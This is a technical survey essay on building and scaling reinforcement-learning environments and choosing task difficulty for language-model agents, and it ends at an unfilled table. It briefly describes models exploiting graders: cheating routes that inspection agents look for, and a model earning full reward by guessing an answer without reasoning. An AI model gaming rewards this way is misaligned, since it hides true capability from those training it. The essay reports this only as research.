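- A planning agent checks that the project runs in a container and that a program can verify the result. It picks a starting point, designs several substantial pieces of work and lists what the tests should check.
- A building agent installs the software, writes the tests and the prompt, tries everything out and removes traces of the solution.
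- Several different agents attempt the task.
- A quality-inspection agent reads the environment and the records of these attempts. It looks for faults in the environment, factual errors, tests that don't match the prompt, and ways to cheat.
- If the task fails inspection, a repair agent fixes the errors and adjusts any checks that are too easy or too hard. The task then goes back for another inspection.

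DeepSeek re-examines a task each time it is used in a new training run, because the new attempts may expose flaws that earlier ones missed. Xiaomi similarly audits trial attempts, but at DeepSeek models also do most of the work of building the tasks.

DeepSeek says it made no change to its learning algorithms for this model, and that better data and environments "account for essentially all of the observed gains" in this stage of training. If that is right, it strongly supports both the view that environments are the bottleneck and the view that models can remove it. However, this is DeepSeek's own judgement, and its published training curves show that scores rose with more RL, not that better tasks caused the rise. The model also had a new architecture and new pretraining data, so comparing it with its predecessor can't isolate the effect of the data and environments used in this stage.

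### Making existing environments harder

Models can also rework environments that people have built. *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (Jing, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) keeps a task's goal, facts and grading standard fixed but makes the necessary information harder to reach. In one task, an agent must match a company's customer, bank and invoice records and report any discrepancies. In the original version, the agent can read the records by opening three files. After one round of changes, it has to look up links and prepare an export first. The next round adds an archive, a data schema and an index that the agent must recover, and the last complicates how the data are encoded.

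DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needed three tool calls to do the original task and scored 0.98. In the final version it made 171 calls, reached its limit of 50 turns while still collecting the records, and scored zero.

GPT-5.6 Sol proposes the changes. A program then replays them from the previous version and confirms that an agent can still recover everything it needs. Each accepted version becomes the starting point for the next round, up to a limit of ten. On a benchmark of 105 workplace tasks, V4.1-Flash's success rate fell from 83% to 60% after one round, to 17% after two, and to 5% with the limit set at ten.

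Building each change on the last was essential. On 15 of the tasks, V4.1-Flash succeeded 7% of the time when the changes accumulated, but 93% of the time when the proposer started from the original environment in every round.

Jing and colleagues then trained three small models to imitate V4.1-Flash's attempts, using 8,428 attempts from either the original or the altered environments. Models trained on attempts from the altered environments scored 7 to 15 points higher on the unaltered benchmarks in all nine comparisons. The largest gain was on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, where the score was 38.2% compared with 23.6%.

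Most of the added difficulty in the invoice task is bureaucracy. Getting the records takes much longer, but matching them is no harder than before. Real offices have many such obstacles, so practice at getting past them may well be useful, as the gains on the original tasks suggest. The two training sets had the same number of attempts, but those in the harder environments probably contained more steps, which could account for some of the gain. The experiment also used imitation, so it doesn't show how well RL would work in these environments.

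### Models that set themselves problems

*Absolute Zero*, which Zhao, Wu and colleagues published in 2025, uses a single model to both propose tasks and solve them. The model writes short Python programs and then has to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. A Python interpreter runs the code and supplies the right answer, so nobody has to write problems or solutions.

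The solver earns a reward for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on the solver's pass rate $p$ on the new problem. It is zero if the solver always fails or always succeeds, and $1 - p$ otherwise. This training raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter coding model by about 15 points on mathematics tests and 5 points on coding tests. The mathematics gain is striking because the training used only programs, though the model's pretraining data had already included a lot of human mathematics.

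In GenEnv, a related system, one language model generates and simulates environments while another learns in them. Jiaxin Zhang (2026), in *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, gives the generator's reward as

$$R(p) = e^{-\beta (p - \alpha)^2}$$

where $\alpha$ is the target pass rate, about 0.5, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the reward falls away from it. Compare a problem that the learner solves in one of eight attempts with one that it solves in four of eight. *Absolute Zero*'s rule gives the proposer 0.875 for the first and 0.5 for the second. With $\beta = 10$, GenEnv's rule gives about 0.25 and 1. The two systems therefore rank the same problems in opposite orders, although both avoid the impossible and the trivial.

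In *Absolute Zero*, the interpreter ensures that a solution exists, as the antagonist does in PAIRED. The interpreter does this more reliably, but only for problems about programs. Later systems have tried to cover a wider range of problems. Jing and colleagues mention SPICE, which bases its problems on a collection of documents, and SPADE, which trains an environment designer together with a learner.

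### How much human work remains

All of these systems depend on human input. DeepSeek uses its employees' work and complaints, Jing and colleagues use 294 tasks from existing benchmarks, and *Absolute Zero* uses an existing programming language and interpreter. Someone also has to choose the types of task and write the checks that every generated task must pass. The systems mostly replace the labour of writing each task by hand.

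Altering existing tasks automatically can save a lot of money. Each accepted change in Jing and colleagues' method took an average of 89,000 tokens and less than two minutes. At $15 per million tokens, the price Erdil and colleagues used in their estimates, each change would cost about $1.30, whereas most of the tasks that labs were buying in early 2026 cost $200 to $2,000. The $1.30 leaves out failed branches and trial attempts, and it covers only altering a task that someone else had already built. Even if the full cost were 20 times higher, it would still be under $30.

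Checking generated tasks saves less labor, at least when people do it. In *QUEST*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) generated research tasks for web-searching agents, each with a tree of criteria and a program to grade the answer. A single task could have more than 100 criteria and 2,000 lines of grading code, and could take a person over an hour to inspect. Ten annotators inspected 100 of the 5,934 finished tasks with checkable answers. Inspecting all of them at an hour each would take one person about three working years.

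Labs also still buy many expert-made tasks, which they would have little reason to do if generated tasks were already as good. So far, generated tasks seem to supplement human-made ones more than replace them.

### Are generated tasks correct and varied?

Most generated tasks are faulty at first. Xie and colleagues began with 17,000 tasks with checkable answers. Refining the tasks' criteria left 8,737, the next check left 6,230, and removing those with faulty grading programs left 5,934, about 35% of the original number. This is wasteful but not necessarily a problem, since computing power is cheaper than expert time.

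In the sample of 100 surviving tasks, annotators approved 99% of the questions and 97% of the grading programs. They also agreed with 108 of 110 verdicts by the programs. In the other two cases, the program had accepted a wrong answer.

But the annotators drew their sample from the tasks meant for imitation, all of which another model had already solved. Xie and colleagues set aside for RL the 864 tasks that this model never solved. A task with a contradictory question or an impossible criterion would end up in that group, so the error rate there is probably higher. In an earlier check, before a model had to solve the tasks, annotators found mistakes in the criteria of six out of 50 grading programs, and two of the 50 wouldn't run properly.

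In *WorkFactory*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when faulty tasks are not filtered out. They generated 112,686 office tasks covering 612 occupations. One task is to compare suppliers using prices and demand forecasts spread over several files. Such tasks go wrong easily because a discount in one file may contradict the quantities in another. In three trials with 5,000 tasks each, a model attempted every task and reported serious defects.

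| Method | Files contradict each other | A needed calculation can't be done | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan file by file | 32.8% | 24.9% | 1,245 |
| Plan every fact and where it belongs | 25.7% | 6.9% | 1,293 |
| The same, then repair after trial attempts | 4.8% | 3.3% | 1,326 |

The last column is the Elo rating, based on pairwise comparisons, of a model that learned by imitating attempts at the tasks. Better tasks produced better models. More detailed planning also raised the share of tasks that leaked part of the answer from 1.9% to 3.4%, before repair brought it down to 0.8%. A model did all the inspecting, so defects that models tend to overlook wouldn't appear in the table.

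Changing the teacher gave Zeng and colleagues a larger gain than the 81 points from better tasks. On the same 30,000 tasks, a student that imitated GLM-5.3 scored 235 points higher than one that imitated an earlier DeepSeek model. In imitation learning, a good teacher can matter more than a good task. RL has no teacher to imitate, so flaws in the task may do more harm.

Variety is harder to judge than correctness. Builders try to ensure it by starting from varied material. Xie and colleagues used Google's trending searches, and Zeng and colleagues used lists of occupations. But 612 occupations may not require 612 different skills, since an accountant and a hospital administrator may both fill in spreadsheets. In *WorkFactory*, the first 5,000 tasks raised one model's rating by 447 points, and the last 35,000 or so raised it by only 13. The later tasks may have been too similar to the earlier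 ones, or the model may have had little left to learn from its teacher model, which was rated only about 80 points higher by then.

### Tasks beyond the builder's ability

The most serious doubt is whether a model can write useful tasks that it can't yet solve. If it can't, generated environments would bring weaker models up to the level of the best ones but do little to improve the best ones. Xie and colleagues, for example, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the tasks for a much smaller model, but a leading lab has no stronger model to write tasks for its best one.

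Some kinds of task avoid this because they are much easier to create than to solve. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* describes SWE-smith, which takes a working repository and changes the code until a test fails. The original code proves that a solution exists, and breaking a program takes less skill than finding the fault. DeepSeek creates search questions in a similar way. One agent explores an obscure subject and writes a question from what it has found. Other agents then try to answer it without having done the same research. DeepSeek keeps the question only if the reference answer is correct and all the other agents' answers are wrong.

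DeepSeek's 12% result shows that the method can produce tasks the builder usually fails. The model can still solve these tasks sometimes, because V3.2's filter removed every task that it failed 100 times in a row. A task with a true pass rate of 1% has a 63% chance of surviving that filter, and a task with a pass rate of 0.1% has less than a 10% chance. The filter is sensible, since an unsolved task could be broken and GRPO learns nothing when every attempt fails. But like PAIRED's antagonist, the filter can't distinguish a task that is too hard for now from one that is impossible.

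An independent check can remove that limit. A proof checker like AlphaProof's can grade a proof of a theorem that nobody has proved before, and an existing program can grade an attempt to replicate it, as in Barnett and colleagues' proposal. The builder then doesn't need to know the answer, although the model in training still has to succeed occasionally to learn. Failures that employees report also help by pointing to weaknesses that the model might never have tested otherwise.

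This leaves work where recognising a good answer takes as much expertise as producing one. A model that can't tell a sound experimental plan from one that only looks sound will write poor tasks about experiments and poor criteria for grading them. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash matches leading closed models on everyday coding and office work, but still trails much larger models on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. This may be because the smaller model knows less science, but we would also expect this gap if generated tasks are worst in the subjects that the model building them knows least about.

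## Does practice in more environments carry over to new ones?

Generating many environments is only worthwhile if what a model learns in them is useful elsewhere. DeepSeek's test of V3.2 suggested that it can be, but the test didn't vary the number of environments. Several groups have now varied it, mostly with small open models, and they disagree about whether adding environments keeps helping.

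### New tasks and new environments

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters in one environment at a time, then tested them in five text-based environments: an online shop, question answering with a search engine, a crafting game based on Minecraft, a simulated household and a grid world.

Practice carried over well to new tasks in the same environment. Xi and colleagues divided the tasks into easy and hard by how well the untrained 7-billion-parameter model did on them. When that model practised only on easy shopping tasks, its score on the hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. Part of the gain probably came from learning how the shop works, which helps with every task in it. In the grid world, practice on easy tasks cut the smaller model's average number of turns from 10.8 to 4.2.

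Practice carried over much less to other environments. For the 7-billion model, the gains in points were:

| Trained in | Gain in the same environment | Average gain in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Online shop | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| Search questions | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| Crafting game | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| Household | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| Grid world | +21.8 | −3.2 |

The average gain is 41 points in the training environment and 3.4 elsewhere. The loss in the last row comes mainly from the shop, where the score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. The grid world lists the valid actions at every step and the shop doesn't, so the model may have come to depend on the list. But the 3-billion-parameter model's shop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after training in the grid world. It's hard to predict how training in only one environment will affect performance in another.

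Training in several environments worked better. The models could learn them one after another while forgetting little, and training on a mixture gave good results overall. But five environments are very few, and labs want to know what happens with hundreds.

### Doubling environments, tasks and rollouts

He et al. separately varied the number of environments, tasks and rollouts, using Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. In their main experiment, the 8-billion-parameter model solved mathematics problems with Python tools. They varied the environments from 8 to 256, the tasks from 320 to 10,240, and the rollouts per task-environment pair from 1 to 32. Each time, they kept the other two quantities fixed, at 256 environments, 10,240 tasks or eight rollouts per pair.

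Every run in the environment sweep used 10,240 tasks, about two million rollouts and 1,000 updates. Adding environments therefore reduced the practice in each one, from 32,000 visits to 1,000, so extra practice can't explain the gains. In the rollout sweep, runs with more rollouts also used more computing power, which made adding rollouts look slightly more effective than it was.

To compare the sweeps, He and colleagues turned the success rate $p$ on held-out tasks into a loss, $L = -\ln p$, and fitted the curve

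$$L(D) = K D^{-\alpha} + L_\infty$$

where $D$ is the number of environments, tasks or rollouts, and $L_\infty$ is the loss that remains however large $D$ gets. The rest is the reducible loss. Doubling $D$ multiplies it by $2^{-\alpha}$, so a larger exponent $\alpha$ means a faster improvement.

| Quantity | Exponent | Cut in reducible loss from doubling it | Increase needed to halve the reducible loss |
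|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 25% | 5.4 times |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 16% | 14 times |
| Rollouts | 0.11 | 7% | About 550 times |

Environments ranked first and rollouts last in all 21 tested combinations of model, learning algorithm and type of work. The algorithms included PPO and GRPO, and the models included Qwen and a Llama model.

Each cut applies only to its own part of the loss. When all three quantities can vary, each has a separate term, so doubling the environments does not change the terms for tasks, rollouts or model size. With the published constants, the environment term at 256 environments is about 0.35. Doubling to 512 lowers it by 0.086, which multiplies the success rate by $e^{0.086}$, or about 1.09. A model that solved 31% of the problems would then solve about 34%.

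Even this looks optimistic compared with the runs that He and colleagues did beforehand to choose their fixed values. With the same model and the same kind of problems, going from 64 to 512 environments raised success from 28.1% to 31.5%, while the fitted constants imply about 40%. An eightfold increase in tasks, from roughly 2,600 to 20,500, added 3.3 points, almost the same as the 3.4 points from adding environments, and going from 4 to 32 rollouts added 2.6 points. These similar gains are hard to reconcile with such different exponents. He and colleagues claim only the order of the exponents, not their exact values, and the evidence may not support even that order.

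### New worlds and new structures

The figure of 0.41 measures how much practice with varied tools helps on new mathematics problems. It doesn't measure how well a model copes with a new repository or website. The mathematics environments all share one world, a server that runs Python, and differ only in structure, for example in whether the server cuts off long output or blocks a popular numerical library. The test consists of unfamiliar competition problems.

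In another experiment, He and colleagues kept the total at 64 environments but varied how many repositories these came from. At one extreme, all 64 were structural variants of a single repository, and at the other, eight repositories had eight variants each. Computing power and the number of tasks stayed the same.

| Success rate | 1 world, 64 variants | 2 worlds, 32 variants | 4 worlds, 16 variants | 8 worlds, 8 variants |
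|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repositories | 18.0% | 22.4% | 25.2% | 26.1% |
| Apps | 28.1% | 32.8% | 35.6% | 36.5% |
| Websites | 24.0% | 28.5% | 31.3% | Not tested |

The repository and app results are the study's best evidence that variety helps with new environments, because none of the test repositories appeared in training and each app task needed at least one unfamiliar app. The website row shows transfer only to new tasks.

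He et al. estimate from these results an exponent of 0.44 for worlds and 0.28 for structures, so doubling the worlds would cut the term for worlds by 26%, and doubling the structures would cut the term for structures by 18%. By these estimates, structures are about as useful as tasks, whose exponent is 0.24 to 0.27 in these areas. Most of the advantage of environments over tasks therefore comes from new worlds. But going from four worlds to eight added less than one point for both repositories and apps. The results cover at most eleven repositories, so they don't show whether a hundredth would still help.

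Structure includes much of what engineers call the harness, which in a software environment might cover how the model edits a file, whether it has a search tool, and how test results appear. The gains from new structures therefore give some support to Xiaomi's practice of varying the harness from task to task. Changing only the content, such as the random numbers behind a problem, helped very little, with an exponent of 0.07.

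New structures also run out. The generator varied four features, with 4, 4, 3 and 8 settings, so it could make at most 384 combinations. After that, someone has to think of new features.

### Why extra tasks need extra environments

When there were few environments, adding tasks had almost no effect. He et al. explain that new tasks bring new goals but leave the "interaction grammar" unchanged. In Surge's computer shop, for example, the search tool truncates long lists on the five-thousandth task as on the first, so training there can't teach the model to check how search works when it moves to another company.

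This supports Zhang and colleagues' claim that writing more tasks for one environment won't in general prepare a model for others. It also suggests a lab that buys thousands of tasks for a single copy of Slack will mostly get a model that is good at using that copy.

### How much of the practice can be synthetic

He and colleagues also mixed generated data with what they call real data, keeping the total fixed, and looked for the point at which success fell 5% below its level with real data alone. This happened at about 9.4 generated environments per real environment, 3.4 generated tasks per real task, and 1.4 generated rollouts per real rollout. The best results came at much lower ratios, about 2.4 to one for environments.

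In an equal mix, a generated environment was worth about 0.71 of a real one, a generated task 0.54, and a generated rollout 0.34. He et al. attribute the difference to how directly each kind of data is checked against reality. An environment made of code runs or crashes at every step. A generated task needs only a checkable answer, so it can still be odd in other ways. A generated rollout comes from the model itself and repeats the model's patterns.

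The ratios are encouraging for anyone who hopes to generate most environments, but the "real" mathematics problems were synthetic from the start, and the "real" pool of 256 environments appears to have come from a generator too. So the experiment seems to compare fresh generated data with a pool the researchers had already vetted. It doesn't show how many generated environments a lab could safely add to ones that experts built by hand.

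### What to spend a budget on

Based on these exponents and prices, He and colleagues recommend that as total computing power $C$ grows, developers increase the number of environments in proportion to $C^{0.34}$, tasks to $C^{0.27}$, rollouts to $C^{0.13}$ and the size of the model to $C^{0.26}$. With 32 times the computing power, a developer would use about 3.2 times as many environments, 2.5 times as many tasks, 1.6 times as many rollouts and a model 2.5 times as large.

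The recipe predicted a success rate of 51.7% for a 14-billion-parameter model trained at a larger scale than any used to fit it, and the model reached 51.3%. With the same computing power, spending nearly everything on rollouts gave 42.9%, and splitting the data budget equally gave 47.3%. At small budgets, the split made almost no difference.

Prices can reverse the advice. A generated environment cost $4.10 and a generated task $0.18. Outside mathematics, a new structure and a new task help about equally, so the task is the better purchase. New worlds are the best purchase only while each costs less than about $40, and He and colleagues think a repository with working tests probably costs more than that. The simple website copies that labs buy cost about 500 times the $40 limit.

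That threshold comes from very small training runs, the largest of which took a reported total of about 160 GPU-hours, and it should be much higher for a lab that spends millions on a run. Still, environments can have the largest exponent without being the best thing to buy, so an argument that they are the bottleneck has to include what they cost.

### From ten environments to two thousand

Agents that use software tools have trained in far more environments than these. *Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) built 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools. The process started from descriptions of real online services and product plans. One agent collected suitable data from the web, and another wrote and tested tools for using it. A Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters first imitated attempts by a stronger ByteDance model, then practised with RL.

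The average score over four test areas rose from 18.4% to 38.5% as the number of environments rose from 0 to 1,978. The tests covered databases, web search, longer conversations with tool use, and customer service for an airline. Scores rose most between 10 and 500 environments and more slowly after that.

The full 20-point gain overstates the benefit of variety. The untrained Qwen3 model also averages 18.4% on these four tests, so the starting point appears to be a model with no extra training. If so, the gain includes the effects of imitating a stronger model and practising with RL, some of which even ten environments would provide. The web search score rose from 7% to 47%, which accounts for half of the average gain. Dong and colleagues also don't specify whether the models with fewer environments practised on as many tasks. The smaller, continued rise after 500 environments is better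 evidence for variety.

Fewer environments can work just as well if they are good. *EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used only 85 environments and compared its 8-billion-parameter model with models from two other projects that started from the same Qwen3 model.

| Project | Environments | Tasks | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 0 | 29.2 |
| AWM | 526 | 3,315 | 28.7 |
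| EnvScaler | 191 | 11,572 | 32.7 |
| EnvFactory | 85 | 2,575 | 33.4 |

The project with the most environments did slightly worse than no extra training, and the one with the fewest did best. The number of environments alone is therefore a poor guide to results. The three projects also differ in the quality of their tasks and in how they trained the models, so the comparison doesn't show that fewer environments are better. Of the 4.2 points that Xu and colleagues gained, 1.6 came from imitation and the rest from RL.

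The paper also reports training models on 50, 75 and 85 of its own environments. Scores rose with each increase, but less from 75 to 85 than from 50 to 75, which the paper interprets as diminishing returns. But the last step added only 10 environments, compared with 25 in the step before, so we'd expect a smaller gain even without diminishing returns.

A model's average score can also rise while its scores on some tasks fall. After training in all 85 environments, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on airline customer service rose from 32 to 44, but its score on telephone-company customer service fell from 21.9 to 13.2.

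### When more environments made the model worse

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, got a very different result with multimodal environments, in which the model sees pictures as well as text. They collected 200 of these environments, including mazes, chess puzzles, poker and sliding-block games, and kept 30 out of training for testing. With a fixed budget, adding environments sometimes lowered the scores of a 4-billion-parameter model.

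Zhu and colleagues tested whether this happened because each environment got less practice as the pool grew. They gave every environment 256 training samples, so the total budget grew with the number of environments. Success on 20 environments that were part of every training set peaked at 66.3% with 40 environments, then fell to 42.1% with 160. On the 30 held-out environments, success peaked at 36.4% with 60 environments and fell to 23.6% with 160, even though the model trained on 160 had more than two and a half times as much total practice as the model trained on 60.

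Zhu and colleagues attribute much of this to gradient conflict. A gradient is a list of the changes to the model's parameters that would improve its score fastest in one environment. When a model trains on a mixture, the update roughly averages the gradients. They compare the gradients of two environments by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(g_i, g_j) = \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_j\rVert}$$

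The result is 1 if both environments call for the same changes, 0 if the changes are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite.

Suppose a model with two parameters is trained on a maze and a card game, and the gradient of its score is (3, 1) for the maze and (−2, 1) for the card game. The cosine between the gradients is −5/√50, or about −0.71. Training on both games together applies their average, (0.5, 1). To a first approximation, an update improves a score by its dot product with that environment's gradient. Training on the maze alone would therefore raise the maze score by 3² + 1² = 10, while the average update raises it by 0.5 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 2.5, a quarter as much. Training on the card game alone would raise the card score by 5, while the average update leaves it unchanged, because 0.5 × (−2) + 1 × 1 = 0.

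Practice in one environment can also improve a model's performance in another. After the model practised rotating a grid of numbers shown in a picture, its accuracy at reading such a grid in a spiral rose from 18.8% to 45.8%, higher than the 43.5% it reached by practising the spiral task itself. But practice on tic-tac-toe questions slightly lowered its accuracy on both grid tasks.

### Choosing thirty environments

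Zhu and colleagues then looked for a small set of environments that taught many skills without interfering with each other. They collected 40 attempts in each environment, half from the model they wanted to train and half from the stronger Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 split the attempts into short steps, such as finding the target's position, and merged equivalent ones into a list of 72 core abilities for the whole pool.

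The method starts with an empty set $S$ and adds one environment $e$ at a time, always taking the one with the highest value of

$$\text{Gain}(e \mid S) = \text{NewCoverage} - \text{Redundancy} - \text{Conflict}$$

New coverage is the total weight of the candidate's abilities that no chosen environment has yet. Redundancy is the candidate's similarity to the most similar environment already in the set. Conflict is the size of the most negative cosine between the candidate's gradient and that of any chosen environment, or zero if none is negative. Suppose one candidate has new coverage of 2.5, redundancy of 0.8 and conflict of 0.6. Subtracting the last two from the first gives a gain of 1.1. If another candidate has new coverage of 1.8, redundancy of 0.3 and no conflict, its gain is 1.5, so the method picks the second. The method stopped at 30 environments, once it had covered all 72 abilities.

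Single-turn tasks require one answer, and multi-turn tasks require a series of moves. With the same total amount of practice, the 4-billion-parameter model scored as follows on the held-out environments.

| Training set | Environments | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| Everything available | 170 | 17.6 | 8.3 |
| Random choice | 30 | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| Selection without the conflict term | 34 | 18.5 | 6.8 |
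| Full selection | 30 | 21.0 | 12.2 |

On multi-turn tasks, only the full selection did better than no training. Thirty random environments did about as well as all 170 on single-turn tasks, so the benefit didn't come from having a small set. The conflict term made the largest difference. Choosing environments whose written descriptions differed most gave only 16.3 and 8.3, which suggests that two environments can have different descriptions and still teach much the same thing.

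The case for selection is weaker when computing power isn't fixed. With 256 samples for each environment, the model trained on all 170 reached 20.5 on single-turn tasks, close to the score from the selected set, though it needed 5.7 times as much practice. It still trailed on multi-turn tasks, at 9.8. In the earlier sweep, training on 60 environments not selected this way led to a score of 36.4% on the held-out environments. That is hard to reconcile with the much lower scores for the selected 30.

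### What could reconcile the findings

The use of pictures explains part of the difference between the studies. Zhu and colleagues made text versions of six of their environments and compared one model trained in all six with six models each trained in one. Mixing lowered the average score from 70.4 to 69.5 (1.3%) in text and from 48.4 to 43.2 (10.7%) with pictures. All the studies in which more environments helped used text, including the mixed training by Xi and colleagues. But this comparison mixed only six environments, and a text version of the larger experiment, with 160, would be a much better test.

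The model also had trouble understanding the pictures. On the held-out single-turn tasks, adding a text description of the picture raised the untrained model's score from 13.8 to 30.6. A model that misreads the board fails most of its attempts, so adding environments gives it little to learn from.

The similarity of the environments probably matters too. The 1,978 environments in *Agent-World* all combine a database with tools that the model calls in much the same way, and the mathematics environments of He and colleagues are all variants of one Python server. Much of what a model learns in one should be useful in the next. Poker and counting the spanning trees of a graph have far less in common. If this is right, the tool-use studies found steady gains partly because their environments were fairly similar, and a lab that trains one model on spreadsheets, phone apps, laboratory software and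 games could run into more conflict.

A larger model may have more room for skills that would otherwise compete. Zhu and colleagues trained two models on all 170 environments with a fixed budget. On held-out multi-turn tasks, the 4-billion-parameter model did worse than before, but the 8-billion-parameter model improved from 11.2 to 12.5. The difference is small and comes from only one pair of models, but it is encouraging for labs, whose models are much larger.

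A phase of imitation before RL might also help, since both *Agent-World* and *EnvFactory* used one. When Xu and colleagues skipped it, their 8-billion-parameter model still improved at longer conversations with tools, but its customer service score fell from 32.3 to 29.1. Imitation can't be essential, because He and colleagues started RL directly from pretrained models and still found gains.

Adding an environment probably helps when the model can already succeed in it some of the time and what it learns there is compatible with the rest of its training. If so, the effect depends on the model and the other training environments, and a single scaling exponent can't capture it.

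### From tests to real work

None of these studies tested an agent in an actual job. The closest test is MCP-Atlas, which uses real tool servers instead of imitations. Training in 85 generated environments raised the MCP-Atlas score of Xu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model from 5.2% to 13.8%. That is a large relative gain from training in imitations, but the model still failed about six tasks in seven.

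On MCP-Mark, another test of tool use, Dong and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model improved most on the tasks that most resembled its training environments. After training in nearly two thousand environments, its score rose from 4.8% to 19.1% on tasks with the Postgres database program. It rose from 0% to 4.4% on GitHub tasks and from 0% to 3.6% on tasks with the note-taking program Notion, and stayed at 4.0% on tasks that involve controlling a browser.

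Real work differs from all of these tests in ways that adding more environments of the same kind may not address. He and colleagues point out that their tasks have clear goals and rewards, while people at work often have vague goals and change their minds. They also note that two agents with the same success rate can fail in very different ways, and one may do much more damage than the other. The largest model they used had 32 billion parameters, and they don't know whether the same pattern holds for the leading labs' models.

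## How the difficulty and mix of tasks change what a model learns

A lab has to choose which tasks in its environments the model should practise. Difficulty is the obvious first criterion, because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a task when every rollout gets the same score.

### How often a task teaches anything

Suppose a model passes a task with probability $p$ and makes $G$ independent rollouts, each scored pass or fail. All of them succeed with probability $p^G$, and all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. The group therefore contains both a success and a failure, and so carries a signal, with probability

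$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Pass rate | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 28% | 73% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 70% | 94% | 99.7% | Over 99.9% |
| 98% | 15% | 28% | 73% |

A larger group of rollouts is more likely to yield a signal from a hard task, but it doesn't produce more successes per rollout. At a 2% pass rate, a lab can expect 1.28 successes from 64 rollouts, whether it runs all 64 on one task or eight on each of eight tasks. On average, about 1.2 of the eight small groups will yield a signal, while the single large group has a 73% chance of yielding one. So large groups make most sense when good hard tasks are scarce or expensive.

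Another option is to give hard tasks more rollouts than easy ones. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives the example of moving from eight rollouts on each of two questions to four on the easier and twelve on the harder. If their pass rates are 50% and 10%, the expected number of groups with a signal rises only from 1.56 to 1.59, because the easier question loses almost as much as the harder one gains.

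The people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a pass rate of at least 2% or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. This fits the formula, since 128 rollouts at 2% give a signal more than 90% of the time. The suggestion to discard a task at a pass rate of around 70% doesn't follow from the formula, because eight rollouts would still give a signal 94% of the time. Presumably the model has less left to learn from such a task, and the rollouts are more useful on other tasks. One interviewee would include some tasks the model can't yet solve, alongside others with pass rates of 5% and 30%, because the unsolved tasks may become learnable after some training.

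DAPO, a variant of GRPO that ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in 2025, filters out uninformative groups during training. Its "dynamic sampling" drops every group whose scores are all the same and generates rollouts for more tasks until the batch is full. This keeps the amount of signal per update steady as the model improves, and nobody has to estimate difficulty in advance. But the dropped rollouts still use compute. With groups of eight, getting one useful group takes about 54 rollouts on average at a 2% pass rate, compared with just over eight at 50%.

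### Hard, medium or easy tasks

The formula doesn't say which of the tasks that carry a signal teach the most. Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, considered a lab that can afford to use only a tenth of its problems. They estimated the difficulty of grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K, a popular collection, by letting each model try every problem five times. Then they trained on the hardest, middle, easiest or a random tenth, with the same number of rollouts and updates. The gains in percentage points were:

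| Model | Easiest | Middle | Hardest | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |

Training on the easiest problems worked poorly because the models soon solved them every time. For Qwen3-4B, only 4% of training steps on the easiest set had mixed scores, compared with 34% on the hardest. But the hardest set beat a random selection by only one to five points, so most of the benefit came from avoiding easy problems. Pikus and colleagues also report that only training on the hardest set improved results on a much harder competition. The improvement, from 33.3% to 40.0%, amounts to one of the test's 15 questions.

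*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) seems to contradict this. Medium problems helped most and hard ones least, and training on easy and medium problems together beat training on the full dataset. But the paper counted a problem as hard only if the untrained model failed all eight attempts, while the hardest tenth of GSM8K evidently included many problems that the models could sometimes solve. Both results are consistent with choosing problems that are hard but solvable. Results nearly always improved when the medium set was expanded to include problems that took up to eight attempts instead of two.

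Very hard problems can also make a model worse. The same paper trained models on a single problem at a time, and some of the hard ones had this effect. In one case, the model got full reward on a geometry problem by answering just "40", which was correct, without any reasoning. Such guesses make up a larger share of successes on harder problems. If a model guesses the right answer 1% of the time, guesses are about one in 50 of its successes on a problem it also solves properly half the time, but half of its successes on a problem it solves properly only 1% of the time. GRPO makes this worse because it gives a rare success a large advantage.

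*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared training on easy, medium and hard sets of 3,036 programming problems each. Qwen3-8B improved fastest when trained on the easy set. The medium set gave equal or better results overall, and clearly better results on the harder test problems. Training on the hard set was slow and gave worse results on code, because the model rarely earned a reward.

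The medium problems had pass rates of 41% to 59% and the hard ones 5% to 16%, but these were measured on a different model, GPT-OSS 120B with a low reasoning setting. Most of the problems were probably harder for Qwen3-8B, so a target pass rate taken from this study wouldn't carry over directly to another model.

Pass rates also go out of date during training. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (Li, Chen and Lu, 2026) tracked 1,495 GSM8K problems while a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on the whole collection. Of the 270 problems that began with a medium pass rate, only 56 still had one at the end. Many problems had become easier, but the pass rates of more than half of all the problems reversed direction at least once.

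They then re-estimated difficulty throughout training and tried several ways of choosing problems. Each figure is the average of three runs:

| Problems used | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
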